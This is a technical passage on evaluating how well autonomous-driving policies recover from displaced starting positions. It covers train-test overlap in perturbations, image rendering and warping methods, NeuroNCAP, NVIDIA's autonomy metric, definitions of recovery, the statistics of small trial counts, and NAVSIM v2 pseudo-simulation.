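SimScale has this problem because its training displaces the car in nearly the same way as the NAVSIM v2 test does, although the test scenes were not in the training data. Both use half-metre steps sideways, 5-metre steps lengthwise, and limits of 2 metres and 20 degrees, but their lengthwise ranges differ. They also render images with closely related methods, and the two papers share authors.

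The table above is consistent with that concern, with an average gain of 6.6 points on displaced starts and 3.3 points on recorded ones. Part of the difference may be due to the lower scores on displaced starts, which left more room to improve. Better recovery would also produce the same pattern. The gains on recorded starts show that the planners learned something beyond the displacements, but the results can't show how much of the larger gain would remain with a different kind of displacement.

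RoaD's test does not impose displacements, so it avoids this overlap, but the policy trained and drove in the same simulator. Garcia-Cobo and colleagues checked the effect of this on 75 scenes by switching to another method of rendering the images. The distance between incidents rose from 0.28 to 0.75 kilometres with the rendering method used in training and from 0.33 to 0.58 kilometres with the other. The gain was about half as large with the other method, though the uncertainty on the 0.75 is large (±0.23).

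Changes to other road users can also overlap between training and testing. According to *CarPLAN* (2026), the planner PLUTO trained on altered scenes, for example with the leading vehicle removed or the traffic light changed. The interPlan benchmark tests planners by adding and removing road users and obstacles. *Plan-R1* (2025) argues that this closely resembles PLUTO's training, "naturally favoring" PLUTO. Discounting PLUTO's result would help the competing planner that *Plan-R1* presents, but the benchmark's changes are similar to those in PLUTO's training.

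The remedy is to keep some types and sizes of displacement out of training. For a policy trained on shifts of up to 1 metre and turns of up to 5 degrees, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Test within those ranges, to check that the training worked.
2. Test the same types at larger sizes, such as 1.5 and 2 metres or 8 and 10 degrees, after checking that a return is physically possible.
3. Test a type that the policy has not practised, such as a start 3 m/s too fast.
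4. Report the three results separately.

If the recovery rate drops sharply just beyond 1 metre, the policy has probably learned a narrow correction. A gradual decline is more encouraging. Kieto proposes testing with offsets up to 12 times and heading errors up to 10 times as large as those in training, a particularly wide gap, but has not yet run the test.

It also helps to build the past path differently in training and testing, in case the policy has learned to recognise the method. All of this requires knowing how the policy was trained, and a label such as "without augmentation" may not be enough. GTRS-Dense, for example, trains with random shifts of its inputs as standard, so even the version without SimScale data was trained on some displacement. If the developer can't say what displacements a policy was trained on, the tester should state this alongside its recovery rate and avoid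 ranking it against policies whose training is known.

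## Showing the policy what it would see from the displaced position

After moving the car, the tester has to supply the policy with inputs that match the new position. Suppose the car starts 1 metre to the left of where the human drove. The log contains camera images only from the human's position, and a policy that receives those will plan as if the car were still there. The tester can redraw the scene from above, warp the recorded images, render new ones from a 3D model, or generate them with a video model. The choice depends on the policy's inputs and on how far the car is from its recorded path.

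### Redrawing the scene from above

If the policy takes tracked objects and a map instead of camera images, software can redraw the scene from the displaced position, as it did for ChauffeurNet. Redrawing takes very little compute, works at any distance from the recorded path, and is the only option for the nine tenths of nuPlan's driving that has no images.

However, the redrawn scene contains only what the recording car detected. If a parked van hid a cyclist from that car, the cyclist is missing from every redrawn scene, even from positions with a clear view past the van. Errors in the tracks or the map also appear in the redrawn scene.

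In *Dash2Sim*, Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) reconstructed tracks from dashcam videos of American roadworks, then looked for such errors by replaying and scoring each driver's own path in the nuPlan simulator. The drivers had caused no incidents, so a low score probably meant a wrong track or a misaligned map. They kept the 2,201 of 4,244 scenes where the path scored above 90 out of 100. This threshold probably excludes some good logs too, since recorded human driving scores only 85 on a set of hard nuPlan scenarios.

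### Warping the recorded image

A policy that drives from camera images needs new images for the displaced position. Dean Pomerleau faced this problem around 1990 when training ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he added rotations and randomly chose shifts of up to 1.25 metres and turns of up to 6 degrees.

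Nearby road has to move further across the image than distant road. If the ground is flat and a level camera at height h moves sideways by d, a point on the ground that appears r rows below the horizon moves by

shift = d · r / h

If a camera 1.5 metres above the ground is displaced by 0.5 metres, a point 150 rows below the horizon moves 50 pixels, while a point 30 rows below the horizon moves 10.

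The formula fails for anything that stands on the ground. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. They acknowledge that this distorts cars, poles, trees and buildings. If the base of a pole is 150 rows below the horizon, it correctly moves 50 pixels. A point 1 metre up the pole should also move 50 pixels, but the software treats it as more distant ground and moves it 17. Points above camera height don't move at all, so the pole appears to lean.

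Bojarski and colleagues found that these distortions were not a big problem for training a network to keep a car in its lane. The distortions matter more in a test of whether a displaced car gets past a parked van, because the van has the wrong shape in the image.

VISTA, a simulator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replaces the flat-ground assumption with an estimate of depth. Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, describe the following loop:

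1. Compute the car's new position from the policy's steering and speed.
2. Find the recorded image taken closest to that position.
3. Estimate the distance to the surface at each pixel with a neural network.
4. Place the pixels in 3D space and project them into the displaced camera.
5. Fill the gaps by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, and crop the image so that its missing edges don't show.

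This method works for shifts of up to 1.5 metres and turns of up to 15 degrees. It needs no 3D model of the road, so several hundred gigabytes of video cover thousands of kilometres. *VISTA 2.0* (2021) extends the method to lidar and to event cameras, which record changes in brightness.

Amini and colleagues also tested whether policies trained on warped images could recover in a real car. They started a Toyota Prius at large offsets and angles at 15 places on a test track and counted a recovery if the car returned to the lane centre within five seconds. The policy trained in VISTA recovered more than twice as often as the next best policy, which was trained on human driving with shifted views. The images were evidently good enough to teach lane keeping. But the car drove at about 20 km/h, and the test included no other traffic, which would have made depth errors matter more.

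Traffic is a further problem for VISTA because VISTA selects images by position. If the policy drives more slowly than the human did, the recorded video plays more slowly and the cars in it slow down too, stopping completely if the policy stops.

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) used depth-based warping at the driver-assistance company comma.ai. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, they list the method's other weaknesses: depth estimates are noisy, the method has to invent surfaces hidden in the original image, and reflections and headlights do not change as they should, which is especially visible at night. The researchers usually keep displacements below 4 metres.

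They warn that the visible errors grow with the displacement, and that a policy trained on warped images can learn to steer by them. Pomerleau had seen something similar when one of his networks relied on a ditch beside a dirt road and swerved when driving the other way. A policy that steers by warping errors could pass a recovery test in the same simulator but fail on the road, where those errors don't exist.

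### Fitting a 3D model to the drive

Neural rendering combines many recorded images into one 3D model. A radiance field, or NeRF, is a function that gives a colour and a density for any point in space. 3D Gaussian splatting uses a large set of soft, coloured ellipsoids instead, which are usually faster to draw. In both cases, software colours a pixel by blending what lies along its line of sight, from front to back:

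C = Σ cᵢ · αᵢ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th sample or ellipsoid on the line, and αᵢ is its opacity. If the first has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first contributes 60 per cent of the pixel's colour and the second 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent comes from whatever lies behind them.

To fit the model, the software renders a view from a recorded camera position, compares it with the real image, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times for each scene. Moving cars would blur a single static model, so systems such as *Real2Sim* (2026) model them separately from the background. A tester can then place the camera in a new position and move or remove cars.

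The model is reliable only where the recorded images constrain it. Suppose it places a sign 12 metres ahead when the real sign is 10 metres ahead. From the recorded position, the sign can still appear at the right pixel. But if a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 1 metre sideways, the real sign would shift by 1,000 × 1/10 = 100 pixels, while the rendered sign shifts by 83. The error is 17 pixels at 1 metre and 33 at 2 metres. Other frames help to correct the depth, but as Ghosh and colleagues note, driving forwards changes the viewing angle too little to do this well with a single camera.

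Surfaces that the cameras never recorded, such as the far side of a parked van, are missing. *SPVC* (2026) lists distorted geometry, blur and flicker among the typical faults in displaced views. *CARLA-GS* (2026) reports tearing, especially in nearby vehicles that the cameras didn't record enough of. These are often the vehicles that a recovering car must avoid.

Better depth estimates improve the rendered images. When Ghosh and colleagues added theirs to OmniRe, a Gaussian-splatting method, measures of perceptual error fell by 10 to 19 per cent on held-out images. But those images came from the same dashcams, so they show the road only from the recorded path. Computing image-quality scores requires a real image for comparison, and a log rarely contains one from the displaced position.

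Some developers repair the rendered images instead. *SPVC* does this with a video model, and *HorizonForge* (2026) trains one on pairs of flawed and clean videos. The repaired images look more realistic but can still show a kerb in the wrong place.

### Generating the video

A generative model can produce the images without an explicit 3D model of the scene. Goff and colleagues trained one on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings. It receives two seconds of past images and car positions, the car's next position, and one second of images and positions from later in the drive. From these it generates the next image, adds it to the past, and repeats, producing five images per second of driving. Using the later images, which they call future anchoring, keeps the generated drive heading towards recorded events.

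To measure how well the images followed the commanded path, another network estimated the car's position from the generated video. In 1,500 runs, the commanded path moved smoothly sideways by 0.5 metres in the first 25 steps. On average, the images showed the car moving in the right direction but not the full distance. A tester who relied on the commanded position would therefore record a larger displacement than the policy saw. The network that estimated the position locates lane lines in real video with an average error of about 0.16 metres, so it is too imprecise to verify a displacement of a few centimetres in a single run.

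Future anchoring is useful for training but a problem for testing. In one of Goff and colleagues' examples, the generated traffic light turns green because it is green in the later images. If the policy hesitates at a junction or drives too fast, the model may alter the scene to reach the recorded future. The tester might credit the policy for handling a situation that the model had made easier.

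A recovery test needs the view from a car leaving its lane, but a generative model trained only on ordinary driving has few examples of that view. *ReSim* (2025) notes that developers cannot collect a wide range of hazardous driving on real roads, and trains its model on data from several kinds of sources to compensate.

### NeuroNCAP: driving through rendered scenes

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2025) fits a neural radiance field to each of 14 drives from the nuScenes dataset. At each step, the simulator renders the camera images, the policy plans a path, a controller turns the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car. The simulator then renders the next images from the car's new position.

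The tests follow the European crash-avoidance ratings. Ljungbergh and colleagues removed all moving road users and put one back on a collision course, either standing in the lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. If the policy keeps its speed and steering, the cars collide after about four seconds. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other car, and scored each run as follows:

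- 5 points if there was no collision
- 4 · max(0, 1 − v/v₀) points otherwise

Here v is the impact speed and v₀ is the impact speed if the policy does nothing. A policy that cuts the impact speed from 10 to 4 m/s scores 2.4.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested two planners, UniAD and VAD, with and without a correction step that pushes the planned path away from detected or predicted objects. They also tested a simple rule that uses the same networks' detections and brakes if the car would reach an object ahead within two seconds.

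| Planner | Score | Collisions, standing car | Head-on | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 0.73 | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD, corrected | 1.84 | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, no correction | 0.66 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD, corrected | 2.75 | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD detections | 2.65 | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule, VAD detections | 2.67 | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

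The comparison with the braking rule makes the result for the standing car convincing. VAD hit the car in 96 per cent of runs. With a braking rule that used VAD's own detections from rendered images, the collision rate was 6 per cent. The images were therefore good enough for VAD to detect the car, and most of the failures came from planning. Rendering errors may have affected the planning part of the network more than its detections, but they would have had to disrupt planning while leaving detection largely intact to explain a gap this large.

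A tester could use the same loop to test recovery by starting the car away from its recorded path. The renderer's limits would matter more here, because Ljungbergh and colleagues report visible errors when the car moves far from that path or close to other objects. Their renderer also can't handle rain or pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk. The other car follows a fixed path whatever the policy does.

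Newer simulators address some of these limits. NeuroNCAP fills in the unseen side of a car by mirroring the visible side. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) generates a complete 3D car from a single image in the log, places it in a Gaussian-splatting scene, and runs the planner GTRS-Dense in the loop. Adapting an existing 3D generator to real driving images reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images from 9.8 to 8.0. This improves appearance, but a planner's reactions may not improve by the same amount.

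*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) predicts the internal representation that a planner would have computed from images, instead of the images themselves, in 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. This saves a lot of computation, but the tester needs a separate simulator for each planner and no longer tests the part of the planner that processes images. Wu and colleagues checked the predictions against representations computed from real images, which exist only for recorded positions, so accuracy after a large displacement is less certain.

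### Separating bad images from bad driving

If a policy fails from a displaced position, the images may be at fault. A tester can check this by scoring the policy's plans on three sets of inputs:

1. Real images from the recorded position.
2. Rendered images from the same position.
3. Rendered images from the displaced position, with a path back to the lane as the correct answer.

Speed, route and past motion must be identical in steps 1 and 2. If the policy also takes earlier images, the tester should render those too, because switching from real to rendered images could itself affect the policy's output. The test is open-loop because no real images exist for the positions the policy would reach by driving.

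| Real, recorded position | Rendered, recorded position | Rendered, displaced position | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The policy plans a return; a rollout is worth running |
| Good | Good | Poor | The policy can't recover, or the images are worse off the path |
| Good | Poor | Either | The rendering affects the policy, so the displaced result means little |
| Poor | Either | Either | The policy already fails in the original scene |

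Ljungbergh and colleagues carried out the first two steps on their 14 drives. UniAD's average distance from the human's path over three seconds rose from 1.16 metres with real images to 1.24 with rendered ones, and VAD's rose from 1.01 to 1.16. VAD's detection score also fell, while UniAD's barely changed. The rendered images evidently affected VAD more, so a tester should repeat the comparison for every policy.

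A plan can also change a lot while its distance from the human's path stays about the same. If one plan ends 1.2 metres left of that path and the other 1.2 metres right, both have the same error but they are 2.4 metres apart. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a planner's output on simulated input directly with its output on real input. That comparison is better for steps 1 and 2 because it measures what the rendering changed, even if the human would have driven differently.

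A drop between steps 2 and 3 is harder to interpret because both the car's position and the image quality have changed, but detections can help. In NeuroNCAP's edited scenes, UniAD detected the stationary car in 97 per cent of cases at 5 to 15 metres and 98 per cent at 15 to 25 metres. Ljungbergh and colleagues counted any overlap, or a centre within 2 metres, as a detection. The planner had therefore registered the car in nearly all cases, but this measure is too loose to catch the half-metre errors that matter when a car returns to its lane.

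Real images from a displaced position would settle the question more directly. Bojarski and colleagues' recording car had three cameras behind the windscreen, and the outer two recorded views from either side of the centre. A tester with such a log can fit the 3D model without the images from one outer camera, render that camera's view, and compare the policy's plans on the real and rendered images. This test covers only displacements no wider than the windscreen. For larger ones, the tester needs another drive along the same road in a different position, ideally with little traffic so that the two scenes match.

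If no such images exist, the tester can increase the displacement in small steps and plot the policy's errors alongside the accuracy of its lane-line and vehicle detections. If both get worse at the same distance, the rendering is a likely cause, although the policy's perception may just be poor from unfamiliar positions. If the detections stay accurate but the plans stop leading back to the lane, the problem is more likely in the planning.

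## Running the recovery test and deciding whether the policy recovered

Once the displaced car has a believable past and view of the road, the tester can let the policy drive. The tester should write down what will count as a recovery before the run, because someone who chooses the rule afterwards can classify almost any run as a success or a failure.

### The procedure

For each start, the test runs as follows:

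1. Run the policy from the recorded position, without displacement, as a baseline.
2. Place the car at the displaced start in the same scene, with a matching past path.
3. Give the policy its observation, and pass its waypoints to the controller.
4. Compute the car's next position with a vehicle model, rebuild the inputs from there, and repeat from step 3.
5. Stop at a fixed time, or earlier if the car hits something or leaves the road.
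6. Save the car's offset, heading, speed, planned waypoints and distance to other road users at every step.

A common vehicle model is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. In its simplest form, a car with wheelbase L, speed v and front-wheel angle δ turns at v · tan δ / L. For example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, travelling at 15 m/s with its front wheels at 2 degrees, turns at 0.19 radians (11 degrees) per second. This form assumes that the tyres don't slip sideways, so it suits a gentle return to the lane better than an emergency swerve.

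Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018), in *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*, ran two bicycle models. One followed the human's recorded steering and speed, and the other followed the network's steering. The simulator then warped each recorded image by the difference between the two positions. If the bicycle model turns slightly too sharply, it does so for both cars, so much of the error cancels as long as they drive similarly.

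The baseline run, which starts from the recorded position, takes little compute and makes failures easier to interpret. If the policy leaves the road in that run too, its failure from the displaced position is not evidence about its ability to recover. The tester should exclude such starts from the recovery rate and report how many there were.

The baseline also shows how much the displacement reduced the policy's performance. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for robot arms. On one set of tasks, the policy UnifoLM succeeded in 98.8 per cent of trials from the normal start, but in only 48.0 per cent from states that followed an earlier error. Another policy, π0.5, did slightly worse from the normal start (94.2 per cent) but much better from the disturbed states (64.4 per cent). Errors in handling objects differ from errors in driving, but the change in ranking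 is a good reason to run both tests.

The run should last longer than the time allowed for the return. If the car has five seconds to get back, a ten-second run also shows whether it then swings out on the other side.

### What counts as recovered

Kieto proposes a definition of recovery for the CARLA simulator. The car has recovered if, within five seconds and without a collision, it comes within 0.5 metres of the lane centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and stays within both limits for one second. The last condition excludes a car that merely crosses the lane on its way to the other side.

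One second is too short for that at low speed. Kieto's training drives had a target speed of 18 mph, or 8 m/s. At that speed, a car heading just under 5 degrees off the lane direction moves sideways at 0.7 m/s and takes 1.4 seconds to cross the one-metre band around the centre, so it could count as recovered while driving straight across the lane. A tester can avoid this by requiring the car to stay within the limits until the run ends.

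Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, complain that earlier studies of cars that have lost control each define recovery differently, so nobody can compare their results. Their own definition limits seven quantities. Among other things, the car must be within 5 degrees and 1.1 metres of its path, its steering angle must be below 10 degrees, and it must be turning at less than 10 degrees per second. They also limit the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves.

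They limit how fast the sideslip and the turning rate may change, instead of requiring the car to hold this state for some time. But these limits are so loose that they allow the sideslip to go from zero to its own limit in a single simulation step of 0.01 seconds. For an ordinary driving policy, a holding time is a stricter check and easier to explain.

Judging recovery by the car's distance from the human's recorded path can give the wrong result. Suppose the human drove in the right-hand lane of a road with two lanes in each direction, and the tester moves the car 2 metres to the left. If the policy completes the lane change and continues safely in the empty left-hand lane, 3.5 metres from the recorded path, a distance rule would count this as a failure. The rule can also pass a dangerous run. If the human passed a parked van with 40 centimetres to spare, a car that returns to within 50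 centimetres of that path may hit the van.

The problem is worse if the tester compares the car's position with the human driver's at the same moment. A car that follows the recorded path exactly but runs one second late at 15 m/s is 15 metres behind where the human was. If the recorded path has to serve as the reference, the tester should measure only the sideways distance to it.

The recovery test needs a separate condition on speed, because a policy can avoid most collisions by stopping. *Lao Siji* reports that the unmodified openpilot model had the best collision score of the seven policies compared in the simulator HUGSIM, but that the model often stalled and completed only 22 per cent of its routes on average.

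For a car on an ordinary road, the tester could require all of the following:

- Within five seconds, the car is within 0.5 metres and 5 degrees of the centre line of any lane that leads along its route.
- It stays within those limits until the run ends at ten seconds, apart from any lane change that the route requires.
- It hits nothing, and no wheel leaves the road.
- It ends the run at 80 per cent or more of its speed in the baseline run, unless traffic or a signal holds it up.

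The exact numbers matter less than fixing them in advance and using the same ones for every policy. Reporting how the recovery rate changes with a tolerance of 0.3 or 0.7 metres also helps, since a ranking that changes with the tolerance is weak evidence that one policy recovers better than another.

### NVIDIA's test of 2016

The best-known early test of this kind comes from NVIDIA, where Bojarski and colleagues trained a network to steer from a single front camera. They used only the lane-keeping parts of about 72 hours of human driving. They added images with random sideways shifts and rotations, drawn from a normal distribution with twice the standard deviation they had measured in human drivers. They labeled each altered image with the steering that would return the car to the desired position and direction in two seconds.

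*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an early field test in which a small wheeled robot followed a cycle path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. The team suspected that the network had learned to correct a sideways shift but not a wrong heading. After they added rotated images to the training data, the robot stayed on the path.

Before any road test, the team ran the trained network in a simulator built on recorded video. The test recordings covered about three hours and 100 miles of driving in New Jersey, on highways, local roads and residential streets. Because human drivers aren't always in the middle of the lane, the team marked the lane centre by hand in every frame. The simulator warped each frame to fit the car's simulated position, the network chose a steering command, and a vehicle model moved the car. Whenever the car was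 more than 1 metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back in the centre.

Bojarski and colleagues assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a person to take over, centre the car and hand control back. With N interventions in T seconds, their measure is

autonomy = (1 − 6N/T) × 100

In their example, a network needs 10 interventions in 600 seconds. At 6 seconds each, these take up 60 seconds, a tenth of the time, so the autonomy is 90 per cent.

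The road tests measured the share of time the car steered itself, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in Holmdel, this was about 98 per cent. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without an intervention.

### What the autonomy figure hides

An autonomy of 90 per cent means one intervention a minute, or one every 0.9 kilometres at the average speed of NVIDIA's test routes. Even 99 per cent means one every ten minutes. These percentages assume that each intervention takes six seconds. If each took twelve, one intervention a minute would give an autonomy of 80 per cent.

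Small differences at the top of the scale can come from a single intervention. Toromanoff and colleagues used the same measure on 56 minutes of urban driving. One of their networks scored 99.5 per cent, which corresponds to three interventions, and another scored 99.3, which corresponds to four. On eight minutes of video of sharp turns, their best result was 87.5 per cent, which corresponds to ten interventions, or one every 48 seconds.

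The resets are a bigger problem for measuring recovery. Once the car is more than 1 metre from the centre, the simulator puts it back, so the test never shows whether the policy could have returned from there. A drift of 90 centimetres is not penalised, however clumsily the policy corrects it. A policy that rarely strays but never recovers could therefore get the same score as one that strays constantly but usually corrects itself just before the limit.

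The 1-metre limit also does not depend on the width of the road. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide is already 15 centimetres over the line when the simulator intervenes. An intervention counts the same whether an empty shoulder or a lorry is beyond the line.

Resets also distort the average distance from the human's path. Toromanoff and colleagues compared their networks with a baseline that always drove straight ahead. In sharp turns, the baseline had an autonomy of 0 per cent, while the best network had 87.5 per cent. But their average distances from the human's path were close, at 35 and 28 centimetres, because the simulator kept putting the baseline back on that path. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore used the average distance only to distinguish between networks with similar numbers of interventions.

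By 2020, NVIDIA was reporting the mean distance between failures instead, and counted a failure when any wheel touched a lane boundary. Bojarski and colleagues explain that a limit on the distance from the human's path is unreliable when the road widens or the human is off-centre. In road driving, the mean distance between failures rose from about 10 kilometres for early versions to about 500 kilometres on highways, excluding splits and merges. This measure is easier to interpret than a percentage and doesn't require assuming how long an intervention takes. But it can't replace a recovery test either, since the simulator still resets the car after a large deviation. The boundary rule would also need changing for displaced starts, because a car that starts 1 metre off-centre may already have a wheel on the line.

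### Kieto's proposed test in CARLA

Kieto's protocol of September 2026 starts the car 1, 2 or 3 metres to either side of the lane centre, with a heading error of 0, 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. That makes 30 starts at each place on the map. The tester then plots the recovery rate and the time to recover against the offset and the heading error, which would show where recovery starts to fail.

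This test is a proposal that Kieto has not run, so no recovery rate exists for the policy. The evidence so far comes from ordinary runs without traffic, in which Kieto saw the policy leave the lane or the road, steer back and carry on. Kieto calls this a qualitative observation and does not claim that the policy recovers systematically.

The protocol could also show where the policy's ability to recover comes from. The released policy trained on drives that began up to 0.25 metres and 3 degrees off-centre, but not on deliberate recoveries. Kieto suggests comparing it with a version trained without those small variations and another trained on explicit recovery drives. If the released policy and the version without variations did equally well, the variations would probably not explain the recoveries.

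The protocol needs a few changes before a tester runs it. It has no starts with a heading error alone, so a tester can't separate the effect of heading from that of offset. Its definition of recovery rules out collisions but not leaving the road, so a car could cross the pavement and still pass. Many of the starts also don't fit the two-lane streets where the policy trained. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, moving the car 2 metres towards the kerb puts more than half of it off the road before the run begins.

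The policy's inputs include a series of points along the lane centre, computed from the car's true position, so the network receives the car's displacement almost directly. A high recovery rate would therefore be weak evidence that the policy could find its way back from camera images. Kieto plans to remove or disturb these points in later experiments.

The plot of recovery times can mislead when it is used to compare policies. Suppose two policies each recover from easy starts in one second, but only one also recovers from hard starts, in four seconds. That policy is better, but its average recovery time is longer. Ilie and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing times only on the starts that the weaker controller could handle. They tested 294 starts in a simulation of a one-tenth-scale car, without perception. A standard path-tracking controller recovered from 38 of them, and their learned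 controller recovered from 109, including 37 of those 38. On the easier starts, the learned controller took an average of 0.35 seconds and the standard one took 0.79.

### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a policy recovers in 20 out of 20 random trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

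If the policy recovers in all 20 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is still about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With two failures in 20, the limit is 28 per cent. To lower the limit to 5 per cent, the tester needs 59 successes without a failure, and to lower it to 1 per cent, 299.

The calculation assumes that the tester drew the trials independently and at random from all the situations the claim covers. ChauffeurNet's 20 trials used designed variants of one curve, so its perfect score doesn't support even the 14 per cent limit for curves in general. Repeating a run adds no evidence if the simulator and the policy are deterministic, because the result will be the same.

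Designed starts are still useful for comparing policies. Ilie and colleagues widened their range of starts until no controller could recover from the most extreme ones. An even wider range would have lowered their learned controller's recovery rate of 37 per cent, and they say that the rates are useful only for comparing controllers.

A tester who needs a failure rate should draw scenes at random from a stated set of drives, then draw one displacement for each scene from a stated distribution. The result applies to that set and distribution. Adding displacements within a scene gives less information than adding scenes, because displacements in the same scene share the same road, traffic and rendering faults. If the scene largely determines the outcome, a hundred starts in five scenes may be little more informative than five trials.

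When two policies drive from the same starts, only the starts where their results differ help to rank them. Suppose policy A recovers from 18 of 20 starts and policy B from 14, and that only A recovers from five of the starts and only B from one. Two equally good policies would split those six starts at least this unevenly about 22 per cent of the time, so the tester can't yet say that A is better.

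Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. *Lao Siji* compares policies scene by scene on 433 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that renders reconstructed drives. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ignores differences below 0.020 with three separately trained copies of a policy, and below 0.034 with only one.

### Failures and recoveries that don't belong to the policy

Some tests start from states where no policy could stay safe. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) distinguishes the states from which a given policy can stay safe from the larger set from which some policy could. A start outside the larger set can't be used to judge the policy under test. In the results, every policy fails from such a start.

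A reference planner with full knowledge of the scene can check whether the car can recover from a perturbed start. *Lao Siji* uses such a planner to make training data. The planner looks for paths back to the lane that take 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, and chooses the shortest that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². It rejects that path if it passes closer to an obstacle than the human driver did. The start is recoverable if the planner gets the car back, but only suspect if it fails, because a slower return or harder braking might have worked.

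Li and colleagues screened their starts with policies instead. Four reference policies attempted each start five times, and a start stayed in the benchmark if between 2 and 18 of the 20 attempts succeeded. This removes starts that are too hard as well as those that are too easy, but it makes the recovery rate depend on the choice of reference policies.

Under log replay, a recorded car can hit the policy's car from behind when the policy slows down to recover. Suppose the recorded car is 20 metres behind and stays at 15 m/s while the policy's car drops to 10 m/s. They collide after four seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked. The results show this as a collision from behind soon after the policy's car slows below its own recorded speed. The tester can repeat the run with reactive traffic and report these collisions separately. Ignoring them all would miss policies that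 brake sharply on a fast road for no reason.

*Lao Siji* shows that log replay can also influence training. None of its recovery examples trains the policy to slow down, which the paper says suits tests with replayed traffic. A policy trained this way could score well in such a test and still fail to brake when a safe return requires it.

A slower car can also miss the event that the scene was meant to test. *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. If the policy reaches the junction later than expected, the oncoming car may already have passed, and the policy no longer has to decide when to cross. The paper solves this by adjusting the oncoming car's timing during the run. When replaying a plain log, the tester can at least check whether the two cars still met at the junction.

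If a policy ignores the displacement and plans straight down the middle of the lane, a tracking controller can still steer the car towards those waypoints, and the run will look like a recovery. The tester can detect this by checking whether the saved waypoints form a drivable path from the car's actual position. The tester can also give the controller the human's recorded path from the same displaced starts. If the car recovers just as often, the results from those starts measure the controller rather than the policy.

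Additional rules between the policy and the controller can greatly affect the results. *Lao Siji*'s system limits the car's speed based on the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead. With this rule, the car had an at-fault front collision in about 15 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes, compared with 76 without it. The controller can also cause failures. When *Lao Siji* passed the policy's raw plan to AlpaSim's controller, the car spun in 32 scenes because the plan required more braking than the car could deliver and the controller compensated by steering. Reports of recovery rates should therefore specify the controller and rules used.

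Warping errors can also inflate a score, as NVIDIA found in 2019. Its networks kept improving in simulation while their driving on real roads became less stable. When some recordings of lane changes got into the test by mistake, networks trained only to stay in their lane followed the human driver through them perfectly. The team realized that the networks had learned to follow the path with the least distortion, which is the path the recording car took.

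To measure this, the team recorded the same highway twice, once with the human driving near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and ran the network on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane both times. If the human moved from 60 centimetres left of centre to 60 centimetres right, and the network moved from 30 centimetres left to 30 right, it would score 50 per cent. Networks trained on the human's path often scored above 50 per cent. When the team trained networks on the lane centre instead, the score fell below 5 per cent and the cars drove well on the road.

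## Testing recovery without a simulator in the loop: NAVSIM v2

Closed-loop tests with rendered images are slow because each image depends on the policy's last action. Cao and colleagues avoid this in NAVSIM v2 by rendering a set of displaced views before testing any policy. The policy makes one plan from a real view and one from each displaced view. They call this method pseudo-simulation. Their public test set, navhard, has 450 real views from nuPlan logs and 5,462 rendered ones.

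### The two stages

The test of each scene runs as follows:

1. Give the policy the real camera images, the car's speed and past motion, and a command (left, straight or right), and ask for a four-second plan.
2. Simulate the car following that plan for all four seconds, with a controller, a bicycle model and reactive traffic.
3. Score the result and note where the car ends up.
4. Give the policy each rendered view from around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, and score a new four-second plan from each.
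5. Average the scores from step 4, giving the most weight to the views closest to the policy's own endpoint from step 3.
6. Multiply this average by the score from step 3.

If the policy runs wide in a curve and ends up 1 metre to the left of the human, step 5 gives most of the weight to the plan it made starting near that position. The result approximates an eight-second drive in which the policy replans once, halfway through. Errors that build up over many replanning steps, such as a slowly growing swing from side to side, may not show up.

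The policy can plan from all the views in parallel because none of them depends on its earlier plans. Entrants to the public leaderboard upload only the planned paths, which the server scores.

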